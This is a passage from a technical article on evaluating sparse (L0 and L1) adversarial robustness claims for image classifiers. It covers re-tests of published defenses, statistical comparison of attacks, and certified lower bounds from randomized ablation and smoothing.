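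Croce and Hein concluded from their CIFAR-10 results that the PGD0-trained network was more than three times as resistant as the others. Much of the apparent conflict with Zhong and Liu's results comes from differences between the networks tested. Croce and Hein's L2-trained network, from 2019, kept 13.8% accuracy under CornerSearch at ten pixels. Zhong and Liu's four L2-trained networks kept at least 30.4% under the same attack at 20 pixels, mostly with the help of extra training data or better data augmentation.

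The change in budget could also explain why the PGD0-trained networks had 46.0% robust accuracy under CornerSearch in one paper and 16.5% in the other. Under Sparse-AutoAttack, doubling the budget from 10 to 20 pixels lowered the L1-trained network's robust accuracy by about as much, from 45.9% to 16.9%.

The 2019 figure of 46.0% is still likely to be much too high, because CornerSearch overestimated robustness by 14 and 20 points on Zhong and Liu's two networks. But Zhong and Liu did not attack the 2019 network, so the fall from 56.0% to 2.4% shows how PGD0 training performs under their conditions and does not directly correct a published claim.

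### Sorting the falls by cause

The next table orders the nine cases by the share of the reported robust accuracy that survived the stronger test.

| Defense | Before | After | Share kept | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madaan and colleagues | 55.0 | 51.9 | 94% | weak attack; wrong budget in the paper |
| MSD | 53.0 | 46.5 | 88% | weak attack |
| AVG | 54.0 | 46.8 | 87% | weak attack |
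| ABS | 69 | 45 | 65% | weak attack |
| Binary ABS | 77 | 49 | 64% | weak attack |
| Kim and colleagues | 81.2 | 15.1 | 19% | very weak attack or much smaller budget |
| Xu and Yang | 59.6 | 7.6 | 13% | weak or badly tuned attack |
| PGD0 with TRADES | 61.1 | 4.5 | 7% | training attack reused as the test |
| PGD0, ordinary training | 56.0 | 2.4 | 4% | training attack reused as the test |

A weak attack overestimates the robustness of most networks, and reusing the training attack adds a further error for networks that have learned to resist it. Running the same attack on networks that never trained on it separates the two errors. In Zhong and Liu's comparison, PGD0 overestimated robustness relative to the ensemble by 11 to 23 points on the ten L∞-, L2- and L1-trained networks, and by 54 and 57 points on the two PGD0-trained networks. PGD0's general weakness therefore explains at most about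 23 points of the error on the PGD0-trained networks, and reusing the training attack explains the remaining 30 or more.

The same comparison shows no sign of this second problem in AVG and MSD. Maini and colleagues had also tested with a version of PGD like the one they used in training. But SLIDE, a close relative of that attack, overestimated the robustness of AVG and MSD by only about 7 points, compared with 8 to 18 points for the three L2-trained networks, which were trained without L1 attacks. If AVG and MSD had learned to defeat this kind of attack, the overestimate should have been larger for them.

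None of the nine cases clearly shows a test failing only because it lacked a black-box attack. Omitting one can be a severe error, as the k-winners-take-all defense showed, but Croce and Hein list no earlier L1 claim for that defense. Zhong and Liu avoided this error by running Sparse-RS on sAT themselves. Schott and colleagues ran a black-box attack on ABS, but it was the wrong one, so requiring a black-box attack in every test is not enough.

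These cases do not show how often L0 and L1 robustness claims are wrong. All the re-tests come from papers that introduce a new attack, and researchers have a reason to present defenses that their attack breaks. Croce and Hein reduced this problem by listing all five reported L1 figures they had for their twelve networks, and all were too high.

Evidence that claims held up is weaker. For the network trained with l1-APGD, a separate set of five attacks gave a robust accuracy only 0.6 points below L1-AutoAttack's, but Croce and Hein had built both the network and L1-AutoAttack. GRS came close to the robust accuracy that Zhong and Liu had measured for sTRADES, but Zhong and Liu's own patch attack apparently lowered it by 15 points within the same pixel budget.

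## Judging and reporting the result

A measured robust accuracy can be wrong because the tester used too few images or because the attacks missed adversarial examples. Testing more images reduces only the sampling error. Zhong and Liu measured 75.3% robust accuracy for sAT under Sparse-PGD, using all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The sampling error of that figure is below one point, but the figure was at least 39 points too high.

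### Sampling error

If a tester draws n images at random and a share p of them survives the attack, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% margin is about 1.96 times that. For 1,000 images and p = 0.5, the standard error is 1.6 points and the margin is ±3.1 points. The table gives margins for other cases, in percentage points.

| Images | Robust accuracy 50% | Robust accuracy 10% |
|---|---|---|
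| 100 | ±9.8 | ±5.9 |
| 500 | ±4.4 | ±2.6 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±1.9 |
| 2,000 | ±2.2 | ±1.3 |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 | ±0.6 |

The formula fails near zero. If no image survives, it gives a margin of zero, although a few images in a larger sample might survive. In that case, a better 95% upper limit is about 3/n. For example, Zhong and Liu's PGD0-trained network had 0.0% accuracy on 500 attacked traffic-sign images, so up to 0.6% of all such images might survive the same attacks.

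These margins show how much the result might change with other images and the same attack. They are not an interval for the true robust accuracy, which can be far lower. A result of 50% ± 3 is evidence that robust accuracy is at most about 53%, but the true value could still be 20%.

### Comparing two attacks image by image

The margins above are too wide for comparing two attacks run on the same images, because most of the sampling error cancels out in the comparison. On 2,000 images, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* found that sTRADES kept 58.0% accuracy under GRS and 61.3% under Sparse-AutoAttack. Each figure has a margin of about 2 points, so the intervals overlap. That overlap doesn't show that the difference is due to chance, because a sample with unusually hard images would shift both figures in the same direction.

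The table shows how many images fell into each group. The preprint gives the counts of 100 and 33, and the other two follow from its percentages. The 741 includes images that the network misclassified before any attack.

| | Not broken by the ensemble | Broken by the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Not broken by GRS | 1,126 | 33 |
| Broken by GRS | 100 | 741 |

Both attacks failed on 1,126 images (56.3%). GRS alone failed on another 33, and the ensemble alone failed on another 100, so GRS left 1,159 images unbroken (58.0%) and the ensemble left 1,226 (61.3%). Only the 133 images that exactly one attack broke show which attack is stronger.

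McNemar's test uses only these disagreements. If the two attacks were equally strong, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, with GRS as likely as the ensemble to be the attack that succeeded. The exact p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 100 to 33, in either direction:

p = 2 Σ C(133, i) / 2¹³³, summed over i from 0 to 33.

This is about 5 × 10⁻⁹, so chance is not a plausible explanation. For a quick check by hand, the difference is significant at the 5% level if (b − c)²/(b + c) exceeds 3.84, where b and c are the two counts. Here it is 67²/133, or about 34. This approximation is poor when there are few disagreements, so the exact test is better in that case.

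The standard error of the difference is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n, which is 0.57 points here, so GRS was stronger by 3.4 ± 1.1 points. Treating the runs as using separate samples would widen the margin to ±3.0 points.

On sAT, GRS broke 66 images that the ensemble did not, and the ensemble broke 58 that GRS did not. The p-value is about 0.5, so neither attack was clearly stronger. Running both lowered robust accuracy to 31.9%, from 34.8% with GRS alone and 35.2% with the ensemble alone. A report should therefore give both counts as well as the p-value.

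Readers can't recover the counts from two accuracies alone. On the network that Croce and Hein trained with l1-APGD, L1-AutoAttack and the five rival attacks differed by six images out of 1,000. If the rivals broke six images that L1-AutoAttack missed, and it broke none that they missed, p would be 0.03. If the rivals broke 26 that it missed, and it broke 20 that they missed, p would be about 0.46. Publishing the result for every image gives readers these counts. The same test can also compare two defenses under one set of attacks, by counting the images on which only one defense stays correct.

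Pooling counts across networks can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Over 13 CIFAR-10 settings, GRS alone broke 455 images and the ensemble alone broke 263, and the GRS preprint reports p = 7 × 10⁻¹³ for this difference. The test assumes the disagreements are independent, but the same images recur across networks, and if only GRS breaks an image on one network, the same may be true on another. The true p-value is probably larger, though the individual results for several networks are convincing without pooling.

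### Seeds, restarts and run length

Most of these attacks make random choices, so their results vary with the random seed. Over three seeds on ImageNet at 50 pixels, the standard deviation of GRS was 0.2 to 0.5 points. Reports of an attack's strength should therefore include the mean and spread across seeds. To bound a defense's robustness, testers should count an image as broken if any seed or restart broke it.

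Run length matters too. The table shows robust accuracy in percent under the earlier version of GRS, at 20 pixels.

| Network | One run of 10,000 steps | Two runs of 10,000 | One run of 23,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, generated data | 4.3 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| L2, data augmentation | 11.9 | 10.6 | 10.7 |
| sAT | 34.2 | 32.4 | 32.1 |
| sTRADES | 58.0 | 55.8 | 55.3 |

The attack was still improving after 10,000 steps on all four. Zhong and Liu also observed that Sparse-RS was still improving at 10,000 queries, and stopped there because of the computation required. Many published L0 figures would therefore fall with longer runs of the same attacks. Two runs of 10,000 steps took slightly less computation than one run of 23,000 and did better in nine of the 13 settings, so a second seed is usually a better use of extra computing time than a longer run.

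A practical rule is to keep doubling the number of iterations until a doubling lowers robust accuracy by too little to affect the claim, and to report the last two values. Attacks whose schedule depends on the total number of iterations, such as l1-APGD and Sparse-RS, need a separate run for each total.

### Several budgets

Comparing two defenses at a single budget can hide or even reverse the difference between them. The table shows the robust accuracy (%) of two CIFAR-10 networks under Sparse-AutoAttack, measured on 2,000 images at k = 20 and on 1,000 images at the other budgets.

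| Network | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 15 | k = 20 | k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, generated data | 44.3 | 23.6 | 10.8 | 6.3 | 0.7 |
| L2, proxy distributions | 59.7 | 31.3 | 13.2 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

The L2-trained network is 15 points ahead at five pixels and slightly behind at 20. Someone who compared the two only at the usual budget would miss its large advantage against smaller changes. Besides the claimed budget, a report should include at least one smaller and one larger budget, chosen before the results are known.

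### Checking the adversarial images

A bug in an attack can make a defense look weaker than it is, for instance by changing one pixel too many. The tester should save every adversarial image, load it again in a separate script and check that:

- the network, in its normal test mode, misclassifies it;
- it differs from the original in at most k pixels, or by an L1 size of at most ε, apart from tiny rounding errors in the arithmetic;
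- every colour value lies between 0 and 1.

The GRS preprint ran the L0 version of these checks on every success from every attack. If an image fails a check, that attack has not broken it.

Ordinary image files store only 256 levels per colour value. Levine and Feizi (2021) point out in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L1 Certified Robustness* that an adversarial example has to lie on these levels to be saved as valid data. Rounding does not affect L0 changes to pure black, white or another extreme colour, but it can invalidate L1 changes. Suppose an attack spreads ε = 12 evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image. Each value moves by 0.00391, which rounds up to one full level, 1/255 or 0.00392, and brings the total to 12.05, which is over the budget. The tester has to round the images before checking them if the threat model concerns image files, but not if it allows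 any real number between 0 and 1. The report should say which applies.

### Keeping tuning images separate

An adversarial image is valid no matter how the tester found it, so tuning an attack on the test images doesn't invalidate its successes. But it does distort comparisons, because when a tester tries many settings on a few hundred images, the best one leads partly by luck. The same is true of a defense whose developer chose the training checkpoint that did best on the test set.

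The GRS preprint compared nine settings on 500 ImageNet images and measured the results on 1,000 others. On the two networks used for tuning, the chosen settings lowered robust accuracy by 3.2 and 1.8 points on the tuning images and by 2.3 and 2.8 points on the new ones. On three other networks, they lowered it by 0.9 to 1.6 points. Most of the advantage was therefore real, but the figures for the other networks are a better guide to what a new user can expect.

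### Randomized ablation as a lower bound for L0

Certificates give a lower bound on robustness, which attacks cannot do, but usually only for a classifier built for the purpose. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, certify a classifier that uses only a few pixels at a time. It keeps r of the image's N pixels at random, marks the rest as missing, and classifies the result with a network trained on such images. It repeats this many times and predicts the most frequent class.

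An attacker who changes k pixels can affect a vote only if at least one of them is among the r visible pixels. The probability of this is

Δ = 1 − C(N − k, r) / C(N, r).

No class's share of the votes can change by more than Δ. If the correct class has more than ½ + Δ of the votes, it keeps its majority however the attacker changes the k pixels. On MNIST, with 45 of 784 pixels visible and k = 8, Δ is about 0.38, so the correct class needs more than 88% of the votes for this guarantee.

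Counting the votes over every possible choice of visible pixels is not feasible. Levine and Feizi drew 10,000 random choices per image and used a lower confidence limit for the vote share, so each certificate has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. Their results include:

| Dataset | Visible pixels | Clean accuracy | Median certified budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 96.7% | 8 pixels |
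| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 78.3% | 7 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 of 1,024 | 85.2% | 4 pixels |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 61.0% | 16 pixels |

The median includes misclassified images as failures, so a median of seven pixels means that at least half of all test images have a certificate against any seven-pixel change.

The number of visible pixels also limits how many altered pixels a certificate can cover. With 75 visible pixels on CIFAR-10, Δ exceeds ½ at k = 10, so no image can be certified against ten altered pixels even if every vote is correct. Showing fewer pixels raises this limit but lowers clean accuracy. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) applied the method at k = 25 and certified 13.3% of CIFAR-10 images with 25 visible pixels, at a clean accuracy of 68.3%. It certified none with 50 or more visible pixels.

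The 13.3% also holds at 20 pixels, because a certificate for 25 pixels covers every smaller change. Under Sparse-AutoAttack at 20 pixels, seven of the eight L∞- and L2-trained networks that Zhong and Liu tested kept at most 10.2% accuracy. The ablation classifier is therefore probably more robust at this budget than those seven, although it makes many more mistakes on clean images. The certified figures date from 2019 and 2020, so later work may have better L0 certificates.

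### A smoothing certificate for L1

Levine and Feizi's 2021 method also relies on votes over altered copies of the image. For each colour value, it draws a threshold t uniformly between 0 and 2λ, where λ is a setting of at least 0.5. If t is below 1, it splits the range from 0 to 1 at t and replaces the colour value with the midpoint of the part that contains it. Otherwise, it erases the value by replacing it with 0.5.

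Two images x and x′ can get different replacements for colour value i only if the threshold falls between xᵢ and x′ᵢ, which has probability |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|/(2λ). The probability that the altered copies differ anywhere is at most the sum of these probabilities, which equals the L1 size of the change divided by 2λ. An attacker can therefore take at most that share of the votes from the leading class and add at most that share to a rival. If the leading class leads by a share G of the votes, the prediction cannot change within an L1 radius of λG.

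The proof does not require independent thresholds, so a single random number can determine all of them. Image files have only 256 levels, which leaves 510λ distinct cases. The classifier can evaluate every case and count the votes exactly, so the certificate has no failure probability. The certificate covers only images on those 256 levels, so an attack that uses values in between falls under a different threat model.

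Certifying the usual ε = 12 is difficult because G is at most 1, so λ must exceed 12. With λ = 15, the correct class has to lead by more than 80% of the votes, yet the method keeps only about 102 of the 3,072 colour values on average. For each of those, the network receives only which side of a threshold the value is on.

Published L1 certificates are often for much smaller radii. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares smoothing methods on CIFAR-10 at radii from 0.5 to 3.0. Among the older methods, uniform noise did best on networks trained with noise, certifying 69.8% of images at 0.5, 50.3% at 1.5 and 29.2% at 3.0. On networks trained without noise, it certified about 10% at every radius, which is chance level. The paper reports higher certified accuracy for its own method, which passes the noise through a locally linear approximation of the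 network. A reader should check that the proof covers the network itself, not only the approximation, before using those figures as a lower bound.

### When the two bounds form a bracket

The true robust accuracy lies between the certified and attacked figures only if both use the same classifier, budget unit and images. For a smoothed classifier, the attack has to target the final vote, not the network that produces the individual votes. Croce and Hein's 60.3% at ε = 12 and the 29.2% certified at 3.0 come from different classifiers and budgets, so they are not upper and lower bounds on the same robust accuracy.

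Some differences in budget are harmless. A certificate for a larger budget also gives a lower bound on robust accuracy at a smaller one, and an attack with a smaller budget also gives an upper bound at a larger one. Differences in units need more care. On ImageNet, a rival certificate by Lee and colleagues (2019) had a median of 1 colour value, while randomized ablation had a median of 16 whole pixels.

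Levine and Feizi came close to bracketing the robustness of a smoothed classifier on MNIST. They certified a median of eight pixels, and the Pointwise Attack needed a median of 31. For a typical image, the smallest change that defeats the classifier is therefore more than eight pixels and at most about 31. The bracket is approximate because they ran the attack on only 275 images and counted it as a success when the classifier declined to answer. A stronger attack would probably lower the upper bound, since Sparse-RS later broke many images on ABS that the Pointwise Attack had missed.

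### A checklist for a published claim

Consider this invented abstract:

> We train a CIFAR-10 classifier on sparse adversarial examples. It has 90% clean accuracy and 61% robust accuracy under PGD0 with k = 20, where the best earlier defense has 40%. Our method makes classifiers highly robust to L0 attacks.

The checks below start with those that require only the paper and end with one that requires the model.

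1. Find the norm, unit, budget, data and input scaling. The abstract gives no unit for k = 20. If it counts colour values, the attacker can fully repaint only six pixels, and the 61% is not comparable with results for 20 pixels.
2. Find out which attack generated the training examples. If it was PGD0, the 61% may mostly reflect resistance to that one attack.
3. List the attacks in the test. PGD0 is a single white-box attack, and a weak one on robust networks. A credible L0 test needs at least Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS. For now, 61% is only an upper bound, and so is the 40% for the earlier defense.
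4. Look for randomness, filters, detectors or other parts that standard attacks don't handle. The abstract mentions none, but the method section might. If there are any, the test has to include an attack adapted to them.
5. Look for signs of gradient masking, such as a black-box attack that is far stronger than the white-box ones or an accuracy that hardly falls as the budget grows. With one attack and one budget, neither sign could appear.
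6. Check the number of iterations, restarts and seeds, whether the figure was still falling at the end, and whether anyone verified the saved images. The abstract covers none of this, so the answers have to come from the appendix or the code.
7. Work out the sampling error. With 1,000 images, both figures have margins of about 3 points, so the 21-point gap is not due to chance. That shows only that PGD0 works less well on the new network than on the old one.
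8. Look for a certificate that matches the claim. The abstract has none, so the proven lower bound is 0%.
9. If the model is public, run Sparse-RS on 100 random test images with 10,000 queries each. If only five images survive, the 95% interval is roughly 2% to 11%, which is enough to reject the 61%. If about 60 survive, the claim has passed a serious test, and the next step is the full ensemble on at least 1,000 images, with patch runs added.

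Rejecting the claim is a realistic outcome. The network that Zhong and Liu trained with PGD0 and the TRADES loss had almost the same figures as the invented network, but its robust accuracy under Sparse-RS was only 4.9%.
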